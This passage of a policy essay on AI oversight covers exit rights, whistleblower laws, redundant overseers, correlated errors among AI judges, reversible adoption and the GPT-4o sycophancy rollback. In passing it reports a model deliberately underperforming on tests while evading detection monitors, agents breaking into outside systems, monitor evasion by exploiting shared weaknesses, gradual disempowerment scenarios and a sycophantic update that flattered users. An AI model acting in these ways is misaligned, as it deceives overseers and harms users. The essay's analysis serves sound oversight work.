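If the agency had spent €300,000 at the start on standard interfaces and a trial migration, it would have halved the cost of switching to €1.5 million. It would then gain €900,000 by moving to the rival, or €600,000 after paying for the preparation. The supplier would have to keep the gap below €500,000 a year to be sure of keeping the contract, so it would have more reason to act on the agency's complaints even if the agency never left. Laws can reduce some of these costs. The EU's Data Act, which began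 to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers leave and phases out switching fees, but customers still have to rewrite their software.

Tran calls the practical scope for changing course after a commitment "retained option value". An agency might switch suppliers, modify the system, return to a simpler process, or end the application while keeping the service that depended on it. A tested migration, a funded continuity plan and staff who still know how to do the work are better evidence of this freedom than a termination clause or a list of other vendors. Tran imagines a hospital whose oversight committee can order an AI system's suspension, but doing so could endanger patients because the hospital has no safe fallback.

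There is little evidence about how many institutions could leave. Tran concluded that feasible exit is "largely unmeasured" by OECD, IMF and World Bank indicators for the United States, China and France. These indicators describe resources and policies, such as research spending, that may make leaving easier but don't show that anyone can do it. Records of departures would not settle the question either, since an agency may change supplier because of a price rise or a budget cut. It would be more direct to have a sample of agencies attempt a trial migration and record how long it takes and what stops working.

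### What different departures correct

Leaving may help the person who leaves without correcting the fault. Whether the organisation corrects it depends on what it loses and whether it can work out why people left. When users leave, a developer loses their fees, which mostly pushes it to fix faults that users can see and dislike. Employees' threats to leave can be much more powerful, because their skills may be hard to replace.

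In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs and they would have lost little by switching. But it overturned a decision by the body responsible for overseeing the company. Whether or not the board was right, the episode shows that the power to leave can defeat an overseer as well as support one.

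Governments can also leave as customers. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He allowed six months for departments such as Defense to phase them out, which suggests switching was difficult even for a customer determined to leave. In this case, the government was pressing a developer to loosen its safeguards.

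An evaluator's departure is most useful if the evaluator gives reasons. Under US securities rules, a listed company must disclose its auditor's resignation within four business days and report certain disagreements with the auditor. It must also request and publish a letter from the auditor stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account. In October 2024 Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro, saying that it could no longer rely on management's statements. The share price fell by about a third the day the news came out. A special committee of the board later reported that it had found no evidence of misconduct by management, so such a resignation is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault. A similar disclosure requirement in AI evaluators' contracts would stop a developer from presenting a resignation in protest as the normal end of a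 project.

A state that leaves a joint arrangement may be escaping correction. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if it gives three months' notice and explains the extraordinary events that led to its decision. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The notice period gives other states some time to respond, but it cannot keep inspectors in the country.

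A society can also give up a technology entirely, which lets it escape even faults that every supplier shares. Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations and shut the last three in April 2023. It could do this because it had other sources of electricity, but it still needed almost 12 years.

### Resignations from AI companies

Several AI safety researchers have resigned and publicly explained why. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable future systems, left and wrote that safety had come second to attractive products. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter warning that the world was in peril. The same week, Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher, wrote in the *New York Times* that she had left OpenAI because it was introducing advertising in ChatGPT.

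Some of these statements are more useful than others to people trying to correct a fault. Hitzig objected to a specific decision, which OpenAI could reverse and outsiders could examine. Sharma's letter expressed general alarm but identified no failure at Anthropic that a regulator could investigate. A few prominent resignations also can't show how common such concerns are, because people who leave quietly, or who are satisfied and stay, attract little attention.

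Hirschman's worry about losing the best critics applies here, since if the researchers most concerned about safety leave, those who remain may object less. Such departures may also strengthen a rival developer. Within weeks of leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Its founding gave people who disagreed with OpenAI another place to work, but it also added a company to the race to build more capable models.

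Leaving should make it easier to speak out, since a company cannot fire someone who has already left. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms largely removed this advantage. In May of that year, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

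Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within about a week of the report, the company said it would not do so, removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them. These changes are the clearest correction to follow the 2024 departures, but they required a former employee to risk a large sum and a news outlet to publish the documents. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risks with boards, regulators and independent experts.

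Some of them now have legal protection. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports to certain people, such as the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so the law would be of limited help to someone in the position the researchers dismissed by OpenAI say they were in. Other Californian employees can use the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

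The European Union's general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former workers, who can go directly to the authorities and, under limited conditions, to the public. Its main weakness for AI is that it deals with breaches of law, whereas an employee may be worried about something dangerous that no law yet forbids.

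### Where leaving does not help

Customers' power to leave does little to correct harm to people who are not customers. Suppose that every year an AI model saves each of its 1 million users €100 and causes €200 million of damage to other people. The damage is twice the benefit, but no user has a financial reason to stop using the model. Similarly, Australians who relied on the Medicare portal could not have protected it by cancelling a ChatGPT subscription, because OpenAI was using the model involved only internally.

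Leaving also fails if every supplier has the same fault. Hirschman described dissatisfied customers who move between equally poor suppliers. If each of three companies loses 10,000 customers a year and gains 10,000 from the other two, none loses sales overall. A customer who left OpenAI for Anthropic over the break-ins of summer 2026 would have moved to another developer whose agents had broken into outside systems. That customer would do better to complain, or to support a rule that binds both companies.

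Companies can also leave, and they can use that power against their overseers. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a new model that handled images as well as text, citing unpredictable regulation.

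A company's threat to leave a market is credible only if leaving would lose it less money than complying. A developer that earns €2 billion a year in profit from European customers would lose far more by leaving than the €100 million it would save in compliance costs. Moving its headquarters would not help, because the AI Act applies to companies that sell models in the EU wherever they are based. A large market's rules can also spread abroad, since making one product to the strictest standard is often cheaper than making two. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's influence on car emissions standards.

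But training and internal deployment are easier to move because they need no local customers. A law based on sales does little to control a model that a developer trains and uses only in another country. As the Medicare case showed, such a model can still harm people outside that country. Governments that want to oversee this work have to regulate it where it happens, and they may hesitate if they fear losing data centres and jobs to a more lenient neighbour.

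### If institutions stop needing people's work

A strike is a temporary exit, and it works because the employer needs the strikers' work. Suppose a strike costs a company €1 million a day. If AI systems could take over 90% of that work at short notice, the cost would fall to about €100,000 a day. The workers could still walk out, but the company would have much less reason to listen to them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human labour. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI systems replaced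 most workers, people would lose both the leverage of a strike and the wages that give their boycotts force.

Governments would also depend less on their citizens. They now need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Even a dictatorship needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated security forces would have less to fear if citizens refused to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to its citizens. Companies and governments could bring this about through a series of individually sensible decisions, each made to keep up with competitors, even if no AI system sought power.

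A healthy institution may not be able to restrain a failing one. For example, a government could tax AI profits and give the money to people who had lost their wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people dependent on the government while the government became less dependent on them. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on influencing the politicians who were supposed to restrain them.

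*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents so that the law can hold them liable, defends the political remedy. It argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can share the returns through tax credits or a universal basic income. Present-day democracies provide some support for this, since pensioners have considerable political influence although most no longer work. But their societies still depend on other people's work, so their position may not show what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

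*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how votes could lose their effect. If institutions treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and keep bypassing it, people eventually lose the expertise and standing to contest decisions, while keeping their formal authority. The scenario is set around 2049 and offers a possible mechanism, not evidence that the process is under way. It resembles, on a larger scale, the loss of skill that Bainbridge described among machine operators.

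The comparison with oil states is also less decisive than it looks. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a strong democracy, but it was already one when it found the oil. Its history supports the paper's more useful point that a country should introduce such a tax early, while its government still has reasons to respond to citizens.

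Other replies question how far the process would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption, in several gradual scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress before the loss of influence was complete, by provoking a political backlash or reducing the consumer spending that pays for AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, expects workers to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. Some workers would then keep their bargaining power for longer than others, and they might use it to defend everyone's bargaining power or only their own.

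*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules, so dependence need not lead to disempowerment. A loss of influence would be permanent only if people had no realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect that the power to leave will weaken as AI replaces labour, but they do less to show that voice would fail too. Hirschman observed that people with nowhere else to go often use their voice with special energy. His example was the left wing of the US Democratic Party, which had no other party to join and still won the 1972 presidential nomination for its candidate, George McGovern. Those activists succeeded inside a party whose rules obliged it to count their votes, and people who could no longer strike or withhold taxes would depend heavily on such rules.

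## More than one overseer

If people cannot leave a failing system, a second overseer may still catch what the first one missed. Suppose three testers examine the same AI model and each independently misses 20% of its faults. Together they will miss only 0.8% of the faults (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A single tester would have to cut its misses by 96% to do as well.

Usually, though, overseers have some weaknesses in common. Suppose that a quarter of each tester's misses, or 5% of all faults, have a cause that affects all three, such as a gap in the documents the developer gave them. Each tester still misses another 15% independently. Together they now miss about 5.3%:

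0.05 + 0.15³ ≈ 0.053

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a shared weakness defeats several safeguards at once. The Fukushima Daiichi plant had at least two emergency generators for each reactor, but the tsunami disabled nearly all of them. More testers would barely help, since five would still miss just over 5% of faults. If the shared misses fell to 1% of faults and each tester remained as fallible as before, three testers would miss about 1.7%.

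The calculation also assumes that one tester's finding is enough to prompt a correction. If two of the three have to agree, they miss 10.4% of faults even when their misses are independent. But requiring agreement reduces false alarms. If each tester wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, at least one will flag 14%, but two will agree on only 0.7%. An objection from one tester is therefore a better reason to investigate a model than to withdraw it.

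### The case for duplication, and Sagan's reply

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that merging agencies whose work overlaps, as reformers often try to do for efficiency, can make government less reliable. Engineers had shown that they could build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by duplicating them, as long as one part's failure did not bring down the others. Landau thought the same was true of institutions. He saw the US Constitution as a redundant design, in which two legislative chambers, separate branches of government and the states can each stop or repair another's mistake.

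Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied what she and her husband Vincent called polycentric governance, in which many bodies make independent decisions about related problems. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police services in similar neighbourhoods in and around Indianapolis, and later in many other American cities. Smaller departments generally did at least as well as large ones at patrolling and answering calls, contrary to what reformers had expected. Large departments did better at specialised work such as crime laboratories.

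Landau's duplicates are useful because they do the same job, but Ostrom's police forces mostly served different neighbourhoods. Their advantage came from local knowledge and the chance to compare ways of working. Residents could also tell quickly whether the police came when they called. Nobody gets such regular feedback on whether an overseer can prevent a rare catastrophe, so the police studies are weaker evidence about AI oversight.

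Scott Sagan, who studies accidents with nuclear weapons, objected that people do not behave like machine parts. He argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on guarding nuclear sites, that extra safeguards can make a system more dangerous. They add complexity and may interact in ways no designer foresaw. In 1966, for example, a piece of metal added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. People also work less carefully when they think somebody else is checking, and organisations may take bigger risks because they feel protected.

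Adding a second overseer can fail to improve oversight if each relies on the other and checks less carefully. Suppose one overseer working alone misses 20% of faults, while two who rely on each other miss 50% each. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 25%, which is worse than the one alone. A third equally careless overseer would lower that to 12.5%, so enough overseers can make up for considerable carelessness. But their misses probably won't be independent, because people tend to relax about the faults that others seem to have covered.

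Sagan also pointed out that any extra guard at a nuclear site could be a thief. The AI equivalent is an evaluator with employee-like access who leaks secrets, or whose account a spy takes over. If each of ten evaluators has a 1% chance of this per year, the chance of at least one such breach in a year is almost 10%. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason, as well as a self-interested one, to limit the number of evaluators.

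### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In principle, at least five groups had to miss the fault. Boeing's engineers designed the aircraft, and other Boeing employees checked parts of the work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The FAA's own engineers reviewed it, airlines trained pilots to handle failures, and foreign regulators decided whether to accept the FAA's approval. If each group had independently missed 20% of faults, all five would have missed only about one fault in 3,000.

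They were far from independent. The fault lay in MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem and take over. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, but in a simulator one of Boeing's own test pilots needed more than ten and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing withheld this finding from the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Boeing also asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed, so most pilots had never heard of the system even though they were the last safeguard against it.

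The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports several cases in which such employees at Boeing failed to tell the FAA about possible safety problems, and others in which FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. It also describes how the FAA granted Boeing an exception from having to install a modern system of cockpit alerts. In a 2012 presentation, Boeing proposed arguing that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, with help from the finance department on the "cost story" and support from the Boeing employees whose job was to represent the FAA.

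Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. Even if it had, that is hardly reassuring, because an international panel of aviation authorities found that FAA staff had received information about MCAS in fragments and worked in groups that had little contact with one another. Although many people looked at the aircraft, it was difficult for any of them to see what the system could do.

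The first crash, of a Lion Air flight off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed all 189 people on board. The FAA then reminded pilots how to respond to the symptoms, but deleted a reference to MCAS from its draft. In December its staff forecast that if nobody repaired the software, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, which the agency expected by July 2019. The committee could not establish which of the FAA's leaders had seen the forecast.

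A rough calculation helps explain the decision. The forecast covered an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, but only 387 were in service by March 2019. If every aircraft carried the same risk each year, the chance of another crash before July was only about 2%. But the FAA's staff had assumed that 99 in 100 pilots would respond correctly when MCAS malfunctioned. If only half did, the same calculation gives about one crash before July. Boeing's simulator result was a reason to doubt the assumption, but the FAA's staff did not have that result.

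An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the model the next day, followed by Indonesia. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union's regulator, EASA, were among those that acted on 12 March. That evening the FAA said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Canada grounded the model on 13 March. The FAA did the same a few hours later, after Boeing showed it data and physical evidence linking the crash to an earlier one.

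The foreign regulators grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, but only after the second crash. They had largely relied on the FAA's certification, so they missed the same problem for more than four months after the first crash. The second crash gave them evidence that did not depend on Boeing or the FAA. We can't show that their earlier action saved lives, since American airlines had no accident in the two days they kept flying. But passengers in much of the world did not have to wait for the FAA to be convinced.

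Afterwards, foreign regulators relied less on the FAA. EASA refused to let the FAA approve Boeing's changes on Europe's behalf, and carried out its own design review and test flights. It also said it would examine later Boeing aircraft more closely. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, EASA in January 2021 and China's regulator in December 2021. EASA's review repeated some of the FAA's work and took ten weeks longer, but it made EASA less likely to repeat an FAA mistake.

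### How different are the AI evaluators?

The evaluators working inside AI companies differ in methods and funding, so they are less likely to all share one bias. But they mostly have different tasks, which is closer to a division of labour than to Landau's redundancy. If one of them misses a fault, there may be no other evaluator to catch it.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to embed several organisations "across a range of priority risk areas", but a company could do that by assigning one evaluator to each area. Assigning two to the most dangerous areas would cost more but provide a real second check, especially if they worked separately before comparing results.

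Access is a more serious common cause. The developer decides what its evaluators can see, so if an incident is missing from its records, everyone who relies on those records will miss it. The model itself may be another. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, when prompted, can deliberately underperform on tests in ways that escape even monitors designed to detect this. The finding doesn't show that the model does so unprompted. Deliberate underperformance could fool any number of evaluators who score the model's answers, but someone who studied its internal workings or its behaviour in real use would have a better chance of noticing.

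Americans also disagree about whether states should oversee AI alongside the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of a single national rule argue that 50 different laws would burden developers, particularly small ones. The burden is lighter where the rules are compatible. For example, a developer that reports incidents in time for New York will normally meet California's longer deadline too.

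The states provide less redundancy than their number suggests. New York revised its law to resemble California's, so a gap in one is likely to be in the other. A federal law that set minimum requirements would keep the states as a second check, but one that displaced state laws would leave the states little power to act if the federal agency failed.

### When AI models check other models

Developers use AI models to check other models because people cannot read all the output. Charnock and colleagues note that models screen training environments and monitor training runs, and that people review only part of what these monitors flag. A developer can have several models vote to guard against one model's mistakes, but this helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

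*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

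The study also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of the same applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if the employers' choices had been unrelated.

Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right, so a useful measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure of the form

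*κ* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

where *c*ₒ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. For two models that are each 90% accurate, *c*ₑ is 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). If *c*ₒ is 91%, then *κ* is 0.5, halfway between chance and complete overlap. Their own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and allows for how confident each model was.

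Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84. Controlling for the models' actual accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model, from Meta, 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

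Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. This is worrying because people are likely to hand over more checking to AI as models improve and their errors get harder to spot. However, the result is a correlation on multiple-choice tests, and the researchers could not establish its cause.

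Two studies from 2026 estimate how many independent judges a panel is really worth. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the effective number is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between the judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one, on average. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

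*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. For an overseer, the more important measure is the share of one judge's errors that another would catch. If two judges each err 8% of the time with that correlation, both are wrong on about 4.8% of items. The second judge therefore catches about 40% of the first one's errors, whereas an independent judge would catch 92%.

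Using different suppliers did not help much, as errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from a single company. Older and smaller models with open weights, which anyone can download, made different mistakes from the leading ones, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. This mixed panel was the most accurate on safety-related comparisons, at 71%. On the general test it scored 91.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves, so diversity can also mean including less accurate judges.

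These correlations may be somewhat too high, because the official answer is sometimes wrong when all the best models reject it, and some of Kohli's sentence pairs were ambiguous even to people. The tests were also quite unlike monitoring an agent for sabotage. The mistakes in these studies were accidental, but an agent trying to evade its monitors could look for a weakness they share, which could make the real problem worse.

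*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recommends choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each one's judgment before it sees the others'. Separate judgments stop one reviewer's mistake from spreading to the rest. But results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that coming from different companies is weak evidence that models are independent. Hossain and colleagues propose testing judges on a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes they share. A developer could then choose judges that catch one another's errors, and have people review the types of case that the whole panel tends to get wrong.

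### One overseer for the whole world?

Extra overseers help when each can catch the same fault. Having many can be a weakness if each guards a different place and a failure anywhere is fatal. Suppose each of 100 countries has a 1% chance a year of letting someone build a weapon that could destroy civilisation. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one country fails in a given year is 63%. A single world regulator with the same 1% failure rate would be much safer.

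In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. Of the millions of people able to make a bomb, a few would use it, and no country could protect itself by policing only its own territory. Bostrom argues that surviving such a discovery would require extremely effective policing and much stronger global governance. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he accepts that the surveillance involved could support tyranny.

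The 1% comparison assumes that a world regulator would fail no more often than a country, and that its failures would be no worse. But if a world regulator wrongly judged a technology safe, nobody else would have the authority to act. If the FAA had been the only aviation regulator in March 2019, the 737 MAX would have kept flying everywhere until the FAA changed its mind. People also couldn't escape an abusive world regulator by moving to another jurisdiction.

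*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines an extreme case of sole authority, a superintelligent AI with a limited mandate to govern. Two of the older arguments it draws on also apply to human regulators. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no identifiable group has shown the competence that unelected guardians would need. The philosopher Philip Pettit held that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it.

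Rost's own argument describes a kind of common-cause failure. Holding an authority to account, contesting its decisions and shutting it down all require people to understand what it is doing. These seemingly separate safeguards therefore weaken together if the authority becomes far more capable than people are. A human regulator with a worldwide monopoly on secret information could be almost as hard to check, even without that advantage in intelligence.

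Overlapping jurisdictions would give much of the protection Bostrom wants without a sole overseer. If an international inspectorate covered all 100 countries and caught 80% of the failures that national regulators missed, the yearly risk would fall from 63% to about 18%. A second, independent inspectorate of the same quality would reduce it to about 4%. Nuclear safeguards work partly like this. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sites in most countries, and Western intelligence agencies discovered Iran's Fordow enrichment plant before the IAEA's inspectors knew of it. But inspectors need access, which states can refuse, and somebody has to be able to act on what they find.

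The case for worldwide oversight of AI therefore depends on how far the harm could spread. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice in one country, most of the victims live there, and other regulators can learn from the mistake. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, people everywhere are at risk, wherever the developer trained the model. A common minimum standard makes sense for dangers of that size, with more than one body able to check that countries meet it.

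## Keeping decisions reversible

A fault that every overseer has missed does less damage if somebody can still undo the decision that let it through. People may need to undo four different things:

- *A single action.* A bank can reverse a mistaken payment, but nobody can make a stranger forget a secret.
- *A deployment.* A company can withdraw a product or return its users to an earlier version, which software engineers call a rollback.
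- *The spread of a technology.* Once many people hold copies of something, or know how to make it, its inventor no longer decides whether it stays in use. Many British buildings still contain asbestos, for example, despite the ban.
- *Dependence.* When people have arranged their work or their lives around a technology, taking it away hurts them even if the removal goes smoothly.

Withdrawing a technology may not reverse the harm it caused or remove the need it met. If an agency withdraws a blood-pressure tablet that has damaged patients' livers, the damage remains and the patients still need another drug.

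### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s, economists studying the preservation of wild land worked out the value of keeping a decision open. A government that preserves a valley can build on it later, but it cannot restore the valley after building. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that preservation is therefore worth more than its value in an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, provided the government expects to learn something useful in the meantime. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value.

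A hospital group considering an AI system faces a similar choice. The system would bring a benefit worth €10 million in its first year. After that, it would bring either a further €40 million or a loss of €60 million, with equal chances, and the group will find out which at the end of the first year.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 60 | 0 |
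| Wait a year, then adopt only if the news is good | ½ × 40 | 20 |
| Adopt now, and undo it for 5 if the news is bad | 10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 5 | 27.5 |

Refusing the system permanently is also worth 0, so waiting is worth 20 more than the better of the two final decisions. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines this difference as the quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because a hospital group that cared only about the average result would gain just as much.

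In the last row, reversibility is a reason to adopt sooner, even though people often associate it with caution. The group collects the first year's benefit and pays to undo the adoption only half the time. The ability to undo it would be worth up to 7.5 in advance. Tran notes that keeping alternatives usable costs money, since an institution has to retain staff and test a migration it may never need.

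The group should wait if undoing the adoption would lose it more than 20, including any harm done during the first year. It should also wait if the attempt to undo it would fail more than a quarter of the time, because a failed attempt leaves the group with the loss of 60 on top of the 5 it spent trying.

If the possible loss were 600 instead of 60, irreversible adoption would be worth −270. Waiting would still be worth 20 and reversible adoption 27.5, because in both cases the group avoids the loss. This partly answers Croy's objection that nobody can decide how much to give up for corrigibility without forecasting how bad a mistake might be. The forecast still matters because, with 600 at stake, waiting becomes the better choice if attempts to undo the adoption would fail more than 2.5% of the time. The worse the possible outcome, the more reliable the way back has to be, and that reliability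 is hard to test for a disaster that has never happened.

The OECD points out that waiting gains nothing if it cannot produce the missing information. People learn much of what they know about an AI system by using it, so a hospital group that waits may learn little unless other hospitals use it first. If nobody does, waiting is worth 0 in this example, and a reversible trial is the only way to learn more about the system.

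Economists have disagreed about what quasi-option value measures. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that it is formally equivalent to the option value Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had described for business investments. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two, defining quasi-option value as the value of learning for someone who has already chosen to preserve, and Dixit and Pindyck's measure as the net value of preserving.

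The difference matters when early benefits are large. If the first year were worth 25 instead of 10, irreversible adoption would be worth 15 and waiting would still be worth 20. The information would be worth 20 to a group that had already decided to wait, but waiting would gain the group only 5 over adopting immediately. Using the 20 as an argument for delay ignores the first-year benefit the group would give up. If the first year were worth more than 30, the group should adopt immediately even if it could never reverse the decision.

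The OECD found few estimates of quasi-option value for real decisions. One study of forests in Costa Rica concluded that it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

### Large units and long lead times

Some technologies are hard to reverse because of how people build them. Collingridge studied system-built tower blocks, nuclear power stations, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He found that they had large units, long lead times, heavy investment and special infrastructure, which he took as signs of inflexibility. Genus and Stirling explain that such projects can be cheaper per unit of output while everything goes well, but that society responds slowly and at great cost if the decision to build them was a mistake.

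An electricity company might, for example, build one power station for €5 billion or ten small ones for €600 million each, €6 billion in all. If it discovers a serious design fault after building the second small station, it has lost €1.2 billion instead of €5 billion. The small stations cost €1 billion more if there is no fault and save €3.8 billion if there is one, so they are the better choice if the chance of a fault is above about 21%.

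The data centres that train AI models have most of these features. They cost billions and need specialised chips and a great deal of power. But a data centre that trained a faulty model can train a better one the next month, so the investment commits its owner to AI in general much more than to any particular model. Owners with debts to repay will find it easier to replace a model than to use less AI. Collingridge also thought competition leads rivals to concentrate on improving the same technology and stop exploring alternatives.

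### The rollback and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, shows how a decision can become harder or easier to reverse even when the technology barely changes. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an updated version in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update was too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

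By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days.

The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them by several measures, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

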